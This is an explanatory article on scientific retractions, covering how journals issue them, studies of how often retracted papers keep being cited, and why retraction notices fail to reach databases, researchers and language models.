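# Why retracted science keeps being cited, and what that predicts for AI systems that learn from scientific text

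## What a retraction is and what it is supposed to do

A retraction is a journal's formal statement that readers should no longer rely on a paper it has published. The paper usually stays online, marked as retracted, and the journal publishes a separate retraction notice that usually gives the reason. Journals have retracted about 60,000 papers. Other researchers still cite many of them, mostly without mentioning the retraction. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text that include scientific papers, so retracted findings can reach their users too.

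### How a journal retracts a paper

A case often begins when a reader, or sometimes one of the authors, tells the editor that an image appears twice, that the numbers cannot be right, or that whole pages come from somebody else's thesis. The editor asks the authors to explain, may wait for their university to investigate, and then decides whether to retract the paper. Most large publishers take their rules from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). Nine of the ten publishers compared in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) are members. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) leave the final decision with the journal's editor, unless the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest. The publisher may help investigate and may sign the notice, but COPE wants to keep business interests out of the decision.

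COPE says the purpose of a retraction is to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors", but many scientists still see it as an accusation. The US National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions*, which summarises a report of November 2026, recommends that editors judge whether a paper is reliable separately from the university's inquiry into who did what on purpose, and that everyone treat correction as a normal part of science. *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026) reports that Randy Schekman, who chaired the committee behind that report, spoke of a huge psychological barrier for authors who want to correct an honest mistake. It also gives the usual interval between publication and retraction as about 2.4 years.

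Editors can retract a paper for several reasons. COPE (2020) listed clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, whether because of a major error, such as a miscalculation, or because of fabricated data or manipulated images. It also listed plagiarism, publishing the same findings twice without disclosing it, using data without authorisation, and unethical research. The 2025 revision covers organised fraud in more detail. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, editors should now also retract when they cannot verify who wrote a paper. COPE now names fake reviewers, manipulated citations and the use of paper mills as ways of corrupting peer review, the checking of a manuscript by other researchers before publication. Paper mills are businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell them to researchers who need publications.

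Once the editor decides to retract an article, the journal publishes a notice. Under *Scientific Misconduct*, a set of rules from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), the notice should give the reason for the retraction and a full reference to the article. The article should stay public and be clearly labeled as retracted. Publishers usually do this by changing the title on their website and adding a watermark to the PDF. COPE adds that notices should be free to read.

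Publishers don't follow the rules consistently. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, complained to Retraction Watch that some notices contain only the fact of retraction. Oppenlaender found that 9,526 of the 10,094 retractions at IEEE, a large engineering publisher, carry a code for limited or no information, which leaves readers to guess what was wrong. The US National Information Standards Organization (NISO) has a standard for displaying and passing on retractions, *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), but publishers can choose how much of it to adopt.

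Journals and authors have other ways of amending the record, and people often confuse them with retraction:

| Action | When it applies | What happens to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The author pulls the work before publication | It never enters the record |
| Correction | The paper has a minor flaw or error | It stays, with a correction attached |
| Expression of concern | The editor has credible doubts but too little information to decide | It stays, with a warning |
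| Retraction | Serious flaws invalidate the findings, or there is evidence of misconduct | It stays, marked as retracted, with a notice |
| Removal | The publisher takes the most severe course | It disappears from the publisher's site |

Usage is looser than the table suggests. For example, *Recommendations from the Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science* (Schneider, Woods and colleagues, 2021) counts work that is "withdrawn, removed, or otherwise invalidated" as retracted research.

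An expression of concern is meant as an interim notice. COPE recommends one when an inquiry will take several months, and the editor should later follow it with a correction, a retraction or a statement that the paper can stand. If the doubts can't be resolved, the notice may remain permanently. When an honest mistake, such as a miscalculation, has substantially changed the results but the underlying research is sound, the journal can retract the paper and, after a new review, publish a corrected version in its place. *La retractación de artículos científicos* traces this option to the medical editors' rules. An author who then cites the old version is using wrong numbers even though the corrected ones have been published.

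### Why the ground matters

All retracted papers carry the same label, but what a reader should conclude depends heavily on the reason for the retraction. Suppose a paper reports that a drug lowers blood pressure. If the authors invented the patients, the paper gives no evidence that the drug works or that it doesn't, so readers should believe whatever they would have believed without it.

If the authors copied a genuine trial, the result may well be true, but the copying denies the original researchers credit and misleads anyone who pools trials, because the same patients are counted twice. If they made an honest miscalculation, whether the finding holds depends on the corrected figure, which might be a little smaller or might point the other way. If they supplied fake reviewers, the data could be real, but no independent expert looked at them before publication, and the faked review gives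 readers a reason to doubt the rest of the paper.

A retraction removes a paper's support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, and other studies may still support it. This matters when judging an AI system's answers, because a chatbot that repeats the conclusion of a plagiarised paper may be correct.

The danger of fabrication is plainest in medicine. Schneider and colleagues describe a fraudulent trial reporting that two blood pressure medicines worked better together than either did alone. Hundreds of thousands of people were at risk of life-threatening side effects from the combination between 2003 and 2009, when *The Lancet* retracted the trial.

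Oppenlaender sorted the reasons for 46,087 retractions at the ten publishers, and one retraction can have several. Problems with results or conclusions figured in 39.2% of cases, plagiarism (which here includes copyright claims) in 30.8%, concerns about data in 25.5% and concerns about peer review in 22.7%. These shares depend heavily on one publisher, Hindawi, which belongs to Wiley. Hindawi accounts for a quarter of the retractions, most of them from a mass clean-up, and 92% of its cases were coded as having problems with results or conclusions. Without Hindawi, that reason drops to about 22% of the remaining cases and plagiarism to about 16%.

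### How many papers journals have retracted

The fullest public count of retractions is the Retraction Watch Database. The news site Retraction Watch started it, and it now belongs to Crossref, the organisation where publishers register permanent identifiers for their papers. In spring 2026 Retraction Watch put the total at over 64,000 retractions, but The Scientist points out that some of these entries are expressions of concern, corrections or reinstatements. Such entries made up 6.5% of Oppenlaender's extract from the database, and if that proportion holds throughout, there were about 60,000 actual retractions. Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology, puts the number at about 61,000 for 2010 to 2025, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026).

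Retractions are a small share of everything published. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (2025) found 11.82 retractions per 10,000 articles in Web of Science, a large index of journals. The rate ranged from 3.49 to 33.97 per 10,000 depending on the field, with electrical engineering and computer science at the top and physics at about a tenth of their level. Sokolov puts the current yearly rate higher, at about 20 per 10,000. Both figures can be right, because the first is an average over many years, including a long period when journals retracted very little. In 2021, Schneider and colleagues still used an estimate of four per 10,000.

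All of these numbers count only problems that somebody found, reported and persuaded a journal to act on. Sokolov calls the yearly rate a measure of "cleanup", and the differences between publishers support this. Hindawi has retracted 320 of every 10,000 papers and Elsevier about four, an eightyfold gap. Some of that gap surely reflects a real difference in how much fraud got in. But a publisher's own habits can also greatly affect the count, as they do at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high". Oppenlaender examined a catalogue going back to 1997 and found no ACM retraction before 2020. Of the 354 since then, 98.3% relate to one incident of compromised peer review, and none was for plagiarism. It is hard to believe that more than 600,000 computing papers contain no plagiarism.

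There are other signs that many flawed papers go undetected. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an essay by an editor-in-chief, cites a 2023 study of more than 17,000 publications in which users of PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published papers, had raised problems. Journals had corrected only 21.5% of them, according to the essay. A PubPeer comment doesn't prove that a paper has a serious flaw, so the other 78.5% shouldn't all be retracted, but a great many comments would have to be mistaken for all of those papers to be sound.

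Some kinds of fraud hardly show up in retractions. Sokolov compiled nearly 15,000 records of retractions in computer science, and fewer than 2% involved direct misconduct over authorship. Yet when the Estonian science site Novaator tried to buy an authorship slot on a finished paper, it needed only a few WhatsApp messages, 20 days and 800 US dollars. Publishers can usually document only what they can prove, and these sales happen in private conversations and leave no clear trace in the paper.

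A rising number of retractions may mean more fraud, better policing or both. A study that tracks retracted papers, whether in later articles or in a chatbot's answers, covers only the unreliable papers that journals have caught, since the rest have no label to identify them.

### What a citation is for, and how a language model meets a paper

Scientists cite a paper to credit its authors, to let readers find it, and above all to support a statement without redoing the work behind it. Few readers look up the reference; the rest assume that the evidence exists and that the citing author has seen it. Whether a reference is accurate is a separate matter from whether the paper supports the statement. In November 2026, the National Academies held back their report on retractions for five days because some references had authors' first names wrong. The National Academies' *Statement on Publication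 of New Report* (2026) says that the papers were all genuine and did support the text. A reference to a retracted paper can be completely accurate even though the paper no longer supports the statement.

Citing a retracted paper can be legitimate. Schneider and colleagues accept it when the citing author mentions the retraction, for instance in research about retracted papers. A citation count therefore doesn't show by itself how many people believe a paper's claim or know that it was retracted. A historian of fraud may cite a trial knowing that it was fabricated and retracted, while a doctor who heard the result at a conference may believe it for decades without citing it.

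A scientific paper can reach a language model in two ways. The first is through training. Developers have the model repeatedly predict how passages continue in an enormous collection of text, called the training corpus, and adjust billions of its internal numbers to improve the predictions. What the model learns from a paper is spread across those numbers and mixed with everything else it learned, so it contains no separate file of the paper that a publisher could later mark as retracted.

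The corpus also contains nothing published after a certain date, the training cut-off. If a journal retracts a January 2023 paper in mid-2025, after the usual 2.4 years, a model with a cut-off at the end of 2024 may have learned from the paper but cannot have learned from the retraction notice. A later model may have learned from both, but as two separate texts among billions, and experiments are needed to find out whether it connects them.

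The other way is retrieval. When a user asks a question, software searches the web or a database and gives the model what it finds, and the model answers from those documents as well as from its training. A retraction notice published after the training cut-off can therefore reach the answer. But this works only if the software fetches a copy marked as retracted or checks the paper's metadata, the structured record of its title, identifier and status that databases exchange. An old, unmarked PDF looks just like a sound paper. Retrieval also tends to give the user a reference to check, whereas a model answering from training alone can repeat a retracted claim without naming any paper.

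## How often retracted papers are cited, and in what way

Researchers still cite about half of all retracted papers. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew 400 papers at random from nearly 53,000 that journals had retracted at least two years earlier, and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works. Of the 397 it listed, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. Across all 397, the median was one such citation and the mean was 5.6. One paper received 637 of the 2,210 citations.

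Other samples give higher proportions, partly because they exclude some papers. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports 78%, but only among papers that had been cited at least once, whereas Gracia's sample includes papers that were never cited.

### Where the count begins

Some authors who cite a retracted paper could not have known about the retraction. A manuscript submitted in March may cite a paper that is retracted in May, and then be published in October. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) reports figures from earlier work showing that the median time from submission to publication at medical journals is 224 days, and the longest was 1,034 days. Researchers therefore leave a gap after the retraction before they start counting citations, one month in some studies and six in others. Hsiao and Schneider start in the January after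 the retraction, as several earlier studies of biomedicine did.

The share of citations classed as post-retraction depends a good deal on when the count starts. In their data, the average retracted paper received 12.9 citations before the year of its retraction, 2.7 during that year and 6.2 afterwards. Their rule counts only the last group, which is 28% of the total. Counting from the day of the retraction would give a higher share, up to 41% if every citation from that year came after the notice.

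Published shares range from 23% to 56%. Dal-Ré and Ayuso found the lowest in a study of 460 genetics articles retracted for misconduct. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* reports 47.2%, counting from a year after the retraction. *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (Sharma and Khurana, 2025) cites Tang's findings of 40.9% for retracted papers in *Science* and 47.7% for those in *Nature*. The highest share comes from *Citations After Retraction* (Hartley Belmar, 2025), a conference poster with preliminary findings from the Retraction Watch Database.

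The share of a paper's citations that come after retraction depends heavily on how many it collected before, so the difference between nursing and genetics doesn't show that nurses are twice as careless as geneticists. Suppose two papers each receive ten citations after retraction. If one was retracted within months, when it had two citations, its share is 83%. If the other was retracted after eight years, when it had ninety, its share is 10%. The share also depends on the length of the follow-up, because post-retraction citations accumulate over time. In the microRNA study, the median number of these citations was one for papers observed for six months and 23 for those observed for 66 months.

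Other studies count the papers that cite retracted work. Cabanac and Weber-Boer, in *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, searched the reference lists of 12.2 million articles for work that was already retracted. They found at least one such reference in 674 articles from 2005, or 0.18% of that year's total, and in 13,927 articles from 2024. Their abstract gives the 2024 share as 1.69%, although the counts printed beside it work out at 1.4%. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, used a different and less complete index and found a share of about 0.5% for biomedical papers published between 2000 and 2023.

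The increase since 2005 could have happened without authors becoming more careless. They now have far more retracted papers to come across, since journals issued first retraction notices for 13,210 papers in 2023 alone. They also write longer reference lists, and the average list in Cabanac and Weber-Boer's data grew from 23 references to 34.

Most citations of retracted papers were made before the retraction, and a retraction notice doesn't remove them. Mohasel Arjomandi examined 10.5 million biomedical papers from 2015 to 2023 and found that 2.1% cite work that had been retracted by January 2024. Many of those papers cited the work before it was retracted.

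Some of the citing papers are themselves suspect. Over the following 33 months, journals retracted 0.27% of the papers with one retracted reference, against 0.035% of the papers with none. Part of that gap arises because retractions cluster in certain journals, but among papers from the same journal and year, those citing retracted work were still about three times as likely to be retracted. Paper mills probably account for some of this, since their papers tend to cite one another. Still, journals have retracted very few of the papers that cite retracted work, so most of these citations seem to come from ordinary science.

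### How often authors mention the retraction

Citation counts don't show how a paper is cited, so Hsiao and Schneider examined the text of citations to retracted papers. They began with 7,813 retracted papers listed in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and the 169,434 citations those papers had received by August 2020. They then searched about two million articles whose full text is free to download and extracted every citation context, meaning each sentence or table cell that cites one of the retracted papers. They found 48,134 contexts, of which 13,252 came from articles published after the year of the retraction.

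Hsiao and Schneider searched these 13,252 contexts for signs that the citing author had mentioned the retraction. A program searched each citing sentence for the word "error" and for words beginning with "retract" or "withdr". It also searched the five sentences on either side for words beginning with "retract" or "withdr", and checked whether the article cited the retraction notice. Hsiao and Schneider read every hit and removed 100 false ones, such as sentences about withdrawal symptoms or nerve fibres that retract. If an article mentioned the retraction even once, they counted all its citations of the retracted paper as acknowledging the retraction.

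The search found 722 contexts that acknowledged the retraction, or 5.4%. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the search would miss phrases such as "has since been discredited", which contain none of the search words. Even if it missed as many acknowledgements as it found, about nine in ten contexts would still not mention the retraction.

Some authors who didn't mention the retraction may have known about it and left it out, perhaps because admitting it would weaken their argument. Judging whether they believed the finding requires reading the passage that cites it. Bar-Ilan and Halevi read such passages in 238 documents citing papers that journals had retracted in 2014 (*Post retraction citations in context*, 2017). The vast majority of the citations were positive, including citations of papers with fabricated data. They had picked retracted papers with more than ten recent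 citations, so their sample leans towards work that people still found useful. Smaller studies of single fields also found that most citations were positive (69% of 685 in dentistry and 91% of 131 in psychology).

Gracia attempted a similar reading for the OpenAlex sample, but the attempt failed its own accuracy check, mainly because publishers' websites blocked the software doing the reading. Of the 24 citations Gracia could confirm, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. Gracia rightly presents these as individual cases rather than a measurement.

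Where a citation sits in an article gives a rough idea of its use. Authors usually cite background in the introduction, borrow a technique in the methods, and look for support in the discussion. Hsiao and Schneider compared the positions of citations before and after retraction:

| Section of the citing article | Before retraction | After retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction or background | 24.5% | 29.8% |
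| Methods | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| Results | 11.4% | 9.0% |
| Discussion or conclusion | 28.4% | 31.4% |

The remaining citations were in tables and captions, or in sections whose headings did not reveal their type. Hsiao and Schneider conclude that retraction did not change how authors use a paper. That seems broadly right, but the small differences are all in the same direction. After retraction, a smaller share of citations appear in methods and results sections, and authors are more likely to mention the paper only once (79% of the time, against 70% before). They may be relying on it a little less, or the paper may be older by then and have become a routine background reference.

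Retracted papers eventually fall out of use. Hsiao and Schneider call a paper active in a given year if anyone cited it in that year or later. By 2018, about half or fewer of the papers retracted in each year before 2014 were still active. Across all retracted papers, the active share fell from 80% in 2013 to 25% in 2020. Some of this drop comes from the definition, since a paper last cited in 2019 counts as inactive in 2020 even if someone cites it again in 2022. Unretracted papers, matched on publication year and citation count, also faded, with the active share falling from 60% to 26% over the same years.

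### Whether retraction lowers citation

Most papers' yearly citations rise for about five years and then fall. A rise or fall after retraction may therefore reflect the paper's age rather than the retraction. To account for this, researchers compare retracted papers with controls, which are similar papers that no journal has retracted.

Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, compared more than 3,000 retracted biomedical papers with control papers, each picked at random from the same journal and year as a retracted one. They counted citations to both for up to five years on either side of the retraction. The retracted papers went from 4.85 citations a year before retraction to 1.93 after it, while the controls went from 3.88 to 4.73.

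These four numbers give several estimates of the effect, depending on what one compares:

| Comparison | Figures (citations a year) | Apparent effect of retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted papers, before and after | 4.85 and 1.93 | 60% fewer |
| Retracted papers and controls, both after | 1.93 and 4.73 | 59% fewer, or 2.8 a year |
| Change in retracted papers, less the change in controls | −2.92 and +0.85 | 3.8 fewer a year |
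| Retracted papers, and where they would have been had they grown like the controls | 1.93 and 5.91 | 67% fewer |

The last two comparisons account for the retracted papers' early lead in citations. Kühberger and colleagues suspect that this lead arises because a paper's flaws are found only when somebody reads it closely, and readers pay more attention to papers that look important.

The simple before-and-after figure is close to the others only by luck. For papers retracted within two years of publication, citations rose from 0.62 a year before retraction to 1.53 after, while citations of the controls rose from 0.57 to 5.09. The retracted papers had lost about 70% of the citations they could have expected, yet a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that retraction more than doubled their citations. The microRNA study reports that 30% of the papers with citations had more after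 retraction than before, and takes its figures as a sign that retraction did not reduce citation, but the figures can't show this without controls.

Earlier studies with different controls also found large drops in citations. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compared retracted papers with Web of Science papers from the same field and year that had received nearly the same number of citations each year up to the retraction. Five or more years later, the retracted papers were receiving 81.5% fewer citations than these controls, or 86.2% fewer when the authors had reported the error themselves. Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012) compared each retracted paper with the articles printed just before and after it in the same journal. According to Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?*, they found that retracted papers received 45% as many citations as those articles within a year,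 and that this later fell to 20%.

Kühberger and colleagues found an average citation loss of 60% over the first five years after retraction. Lu and colleagues' largest losses, of more than 80%, begin about five years after retraction. Both findings can be right if the loss deepens with time.

The most recent estimate also shows a larger drop in citations in the second year after retraction than in the first. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with controls from the same journal and year. The retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the controls in each of the five years before retraction, 0.66 times as many in the first year after it, and 0.47 times as many in the second. They still averaged about two citations each in that second year.

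*Assessing the impact of retraction on the citation of randomized controlled trial reports* (Fairhurst, Torgerson and Mott, 2018) followed 218 retracted trials for two years before and after retraction. Citations fell 22.9% below the existing trend in the first month, then by a further 1.9% each month. Compounded over two years, these drops leave about half the citations the trials would otherwise have received. Matched trials that had not been retracted showed no significant drop.

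Trials by authors with many retractions accounted for the sudden part of the fall, losing 48.2% of their citations at once. Since manuscripts take months to appear, a drop that fast suggests that many researchers had heard about the trouble before the journal acted. Trials by other authors showed no measurable drop at first, but their citations then declined by 1.8% a month, or roughly a third over two years.

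Publicity may also explain why well-known papers lose more citations after retraction. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) compared 5,256 retracted papers with others from the same year, journal and field that had exactly as many citations up to the retraction. Papers with more citations before retraction lost more afterwards, both in number and, less clearly, in proportion. The proportional loss was significantly larger for papers with more than 30 earlier citations than for those with one to eight, but the group in between did not differ significantly from either. Widely cited papers also attracted more attention online around the time of the retraction. The few people who rely on an obscure paper may never hear that it was retracted.

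A 2026 preprint seems to contradict all this. Hugo Studd, Alison Avenell, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland tracked citations to 172 papers on clinical trials by the Iranian nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi. The four had reported the papers to the journals in 2019, alleging unethical conduct and irregular data, among other problems. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers, attached expressions of concern to 38, published some other notice on 41 and done nothing about the other 70. According to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds*, citations to papers with and without notices rose steadily, peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined at a similar pace. The preprint reports "little evidence" that any kind of notice made a meaningful difference.

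The retraction notices came five years after publication on average, about when citations would have begun to fall anyway. Studd and colleagues think that by then the trials were already embedded in the literature and in databases. This is plausible, but lateness can't be the whole explanation, because late retractions usually reduce citations too. Kühberger and colleagues found that papers retracted more than two years after publication fell from 5.46 citations a year to 2.15, while their controls stayed at about 4.5.

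The sample probably matters more. Only 23 of the papers were retracted, a small number for detecting a moderate effect. Most of the other notices were milder and harder to see. In a comment under the article, Studd and colleagues point out that two publishers had put many of their notes only on the articles' web pages, where indexes did not pick them up.

The comparison group is also a problem because the papers without notices are by the same author. Lu and colleagues found that when someone other than the author exposes an error, citations to the author's other papers also fall, by 6.9% on average. Researchers who had grown wary of Asemi might have avoided all the papers, which would have reduced citations to both groups.

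Studd and colleagues believe their result holds generally, because the trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. Jodi Schneider, whose study with Hsiao supplies the 5.4% figure, is less convinced but finds the analysis valuable. The larger controlled studies are a better guide to the average retracted paper, and in them the loss of citations was between half and four-fifths after a few years. The Asemi trials suggest that the loss may be close to nothing for some bodies of work, especially where most of the retraction notices are late, mild or hard to find.

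### Retractions that everybody has heard of

The best-known retracted paper is still widely cited, but mostly by people who reject it. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested in *The Lancet* that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was linked to autism. Most of them withdrew that interpretation in 2004, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. Kühberger and colleagues count 642 citations in the twelve years before the full retraction and 867 in the twelve years after, and they offer this as an example of how little a retraction can achieve.

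*Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* (Suelzer, Deal and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,153 works that cite Wakefield's retracted paper. Two people independently read each work, and they judged 72.7% of the citations negative and 8.2% (94) affirmative. About half of the affirmative citations dated from before the paper's partial retraction, and 15 of the 94 were in works that Wakefield wrote or co-wrote.

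Kühberger and colleagues had relied on Scite, a website that uses software to classify citations. It labelled only eight of the citations as contrasting. The two schemes define their categories differently, but the gap between eight and 838 is too wide for definitions alone to explain. This suggests that automatic labels can badly understate how critical the citing authors are.

Acknowledgement of the Wakefield retraction also improved over time. Between 2005 and 2010, 38.2% of citing works mentioned the partial retraction. Between 2011 and 2018, 71.7% mentioned either the partial or the full one, and in 2018 alone the figure was 88.5%. Hsiao and Schneider collected comparable rates from earlier studies, and the most publicised cases stand well apart from the rest:

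| Retracted papers | Citations acknowledging the retraction |
|---|---|
| 54 papers on a radiology method | 1.1% of 559 |
| 265 papers in MEDLINE, a medical index | 4.1% of 4,917 |
| 81 dentistry papers | 5.4% of 685 |
| 46 psychology papers | 16.0% of 131 |
| 20 papers by the anaesthetist Scott Reuben | 25.8% of 267 |
| One Covid-19 paper | 37.9% of 214 |
| Two Covid-19 papers | 47.5% of 200 |
| Wakefield's *Lancet* paper, 2011–2018 | 71.7% of 502 |

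Even for Covid-19 papers, a high rate of acknowledging retractions seems to depend on the retracted paper's fame. In a study of 33 retracted papers on the disease, only four of 19 sampled citations acknowledged the retraction, though that sample is too small to put much weight on. A scandal doesn't guarantee a high rate either. John Darsee's fabricated heart research caused an uproar in the early 1980s, yet only 17 of 298 citations to his papers acknowledged the retractions.

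A paper can also be widely cited without its retraction becoming common knowledge. In 2005 *Science* published a report on visfatin, a protein from body fat that supposedly mimicked insulin, and retracted it in 2007. Kühberger and colleagues found 232 citations before the retraction and 1,192 after it, and note that the later ones very often did not mention the retraction. The first count covers between two and three years and the second covers fifteen, so the paper was cited about 80 times a year after the retraction and at least that often before it.

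### When citing a retracted paper is legitimate

Kühberger and colleagues write that researchers should never cite a retracted paper. Hsiao and Schneider have no objection to citing one properly, and their examples, which go well beyond research on fraud, make the stricter rule hard to defend. A systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, must include a list of the studies found and the reasons for excluding any of them. A laboratory that tried to repeat a retracted experiment needs to name it, and anyone warning that an older guideline relied on a trial that has since been retracted needs to name the trial.

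Hsiao and Schneider sorted the 722 citation contexts that acknowledged a retraction by purpose. In 453 of them, or 63%, the retracted paper was cited as related work, as part of the history of the topic. Smaller numbers served other purposes: 62 gave the paper as an example of problematic science, 40 concerned attempts to reproduce it, 35 explained its exclusion, 33 treated it as an object of study, and 24 warned that an earlier publication had included it. The boundaries between these categories are somewhat unclear, and a second reader who classified 100 of the contexts agreed only moderately with the first.

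Citing a retracted paper as related work can be sound. One article on lung cancer noted that a journal had retracted a study linking a growth hormone to patients' response to a drug, and added that other studies had since supported the link. Its argument rests on those other studies, so it doesn't need the retracted one. But mentioning the retraction isn't enough if the author still relies on the paper. In 20 of the 722 contexts, the authors used something from the retracted paper, such as a method, and in ten they pointed out that its results agreed with their own. A method may well still be reliable after a retraction, but the author needs to explain why. Agreement with the retracted results provides no support if the data were invented.

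The reason for a retraction affects what an author should do instead of citing the paper. If the paper copied a sound result, the author can keep the statement and cite the original work. Sharma and Khurana found that papers retracted for plagiarism or duplication had received about 29 citations each, counting those from both before and after retraction, compared with about nine for papers with faked or doubtful peer review.

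Authors who follow the *AMA Manual of Style*, the medical style guide that Suelzer and colleagues describe, should add the details of the retraction notice in brackets after the paper's title in the reference list. A mention in the text also matters because many readers never reach the references. Of the 493 works that acknowledged a Wakefield retraction, 211 did so in both places and 93 only in the reference list. The other 189 mentioned it only in the text, so anyone who copied the reference from one of them would have copied it without the warning.

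## Why the retraction notice arrives late and gets lost

Authors can acknowledge a retraction only if they hear about it. The news usually comes years after the paper, then has to pass through websites, databases and files, and it can be lost at any point. A 2014 study by Balhara and Mishra, cited in Woods and Schneider's *Addressing the Continued Circulation of Retracted Research as a Design Problem*, suggests that this affects citation. It found that papers collected more citations after retraction when no notice was free to read. Journals that charge for notices may also differ in other ways, so the paywall may not be the whole cause.

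### What the delay costs

A retraction usually comes 2.4 years after publication, and manuscripts already submitted with citations to the retracted paper keep appearing for months afterwards. A journal that publishes in issues may also hold the notice until its next issue, although NISO recommends posting it online as soon as possible.

Databases can add to the delay. *What time-lag for a retraction search on PubMed?* tracked PubMed's count of 2008 retraction notices and found that it did not settle until November 2011, 35 months after the year ended. PubMed had not labelled all of them as retraction notices at first. It may have become faster since then.

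The delay matters most for the general public. In *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022) used records through October 2019 from Altmetric, which tracks mentions of papers on social media, news sites, blogs and reference sites such as Wikipedia. They matched each of 3,851 retracted papers with five unretracted ones from the same journal, published within two years of it by a team of similar size and standing.

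In the six months after publication, papers that journals later retracted received more mentions than the controls on every type of platform. The difference was proportionally larger in news outlets and reference sites than on social media. Some early tweets were critical, but the retracted papers still received more mentions on Twitter after Peng and colleagues excluded those tweets.

By the time of the retraction, there was almost no attention left to reduce. In the month before it, 93.6% of the retracted papers received no mentions. The retraction brought a burst of new posts, mainly about the retraction itself. Excluding these posts, the retracted papers received no more mentions than the controls, and their mentions declined no faster than before. Romero sums this up in Northwestern University's *Flawed research not retracted fast enough to prevent spread of misinformation* as "retractions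 come too late".

The study can't show what a fast retraction would do, because mentions had already dropped to nothing before the retraction and couldn't drop further. But the burst of posts about the retraction was much smaller than the original coverage, so many people who read about the finding probably never heard about the retraction.

Researchers are easier to reach than the public, and citations usually fall after a retraction. But the notice still has to reach people before they cite the paper.

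### The journal's page and the PDF

NISO's standard uses a real paper to show how this should work. On 26 May 2021 the *Arabian Journal of Geosciences* published an article by Liang and Beina whose title combines rainfall in mountainous regions with athletes' recovery from fatigue. The journal retracted it only six months later, on 25 November 2021.

The paper's title should now begin with "RETRACTED:". The colon distinguishes the label from other uses of the word in titles, such as in papers about retracted teeth. The PDF should get a watermark and a header with the retraction date. The journal should publish the notice as a separate item with its own DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for each paper. The notice and the paper should link to each other.

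*Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article* (Suelzer, Deal and colleagues, 2021) checked how often journals label retracted papers properly. The study sampled three retracted articles from each of the 50 journals with the most retractions in PubMed. Of these 150 articles, 132 had a label on the PDF and nine had no label on their web page. Only 44 had the label in the title, and only 70 met all seven of the ICMJE recommendations that the study checked. Labelling was consistent across all three PDFs in only 31 of the 50 journals.

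This sample probably makes publishers look better than they are, because it contains only retractions that PubMed had already picked up, from the journals with the most practice at handling them. Studies of single fields report worse results. *Comprehensive analysis of retracted journal articles in the field of veterinary medicine* reports that 43 of 242 papers had no sign of the retraction on the website, and 76 had an unmarked web version of the full text. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites a study of emergency medicine in which only 39% of retracted papers had a watermark.

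Sometimes nobody can add the label. A publisher that takes over a journal may be unable to edit the files it inherits, and if a journal and its publisher have both closed, there may be no one left to issue a notice.

### What the databases pick up

The publisher should also send the change to Crossref and to the databases that researchers search. In the file NISO gives for the rainfall paper, the title has its new prefix, and the publisher has added the retraction date and a link to the notice. The original publication date and the label "research article" stay the same. Software that filters papers by type alone would therefore let the retracted paper through, even though the publisher had followed the standard.

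Many publishers never registered their retractions with Crossref. When Crossref bought the Retraction Watch Database in September 2023, Crossref had records of about 14,000 retractions and Retraction Watch had 43,000, according to Information Today's *Crossref acquired Retraction Watch data to open it for the scientific community*. Together the two lists had about 50,000, so Crossref was missing roughly seven in ten known retractions. Other publishers give the retraction notice the same DOI as the paper, or delete the paper's record instead of updating it.

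Articles can also be marked as retracted by mistake. In a November 2025 thread on Crossref's forum, someone asked whether 18 Elsevier articles had been marked in error. Si, Salami and Schneider (2025) published a list of papers that had the mark in Crossref in April 2023 but had lost it by July 2024. A lost mark can mean that someone corrected an error or that a valid warning disappeared.

The next step is for databases to update their own records. Suelzer and colleagues looked up their 150 articles in six of them:

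| Database | Articles it held | Articles with a retraction label |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 150 | 150 (100%) |
| Ovid MEDLINE | 150 | 150 (100%) |
| Web of Science | 138 | 82 (59%) |
| Scopus | 146 | 73 (50%) |
| PsycINFO | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| CINAHL | 23 | 0 |

PubMed was bound to get a perfect score because the sample consisted of articles it had labelled as retracted. Ovid MEDLINE draws on much of the same data. The other databases are a fairer test, although the numbers for PsycINFO (psychology) and CINAHL (nursing) are very small. A researcher who found one of these articles in Scopus had only an even chance of seeing that it was retracted.

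In *Identification of retracted publications and completeness of retraction notices in public health*, Bakker and colleagues (2024) searched 11 databases and similar resources for 441 retracted public health papers listed in the Retraction Watch Database. Fewer than half of the 2,841 records they found indicated the retraction. Fewer than 5% of the papers had a warning in every resource that held them.

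The 5% figure adds little to the first one. The papers averaged between six and seven records each. If every record had an independent 50% chance of a warning, a paper with six records would have all six marked less than 2% of the time. The share of marked records is more useful, because a researcher who finds a paper in one database may not look it up in another.
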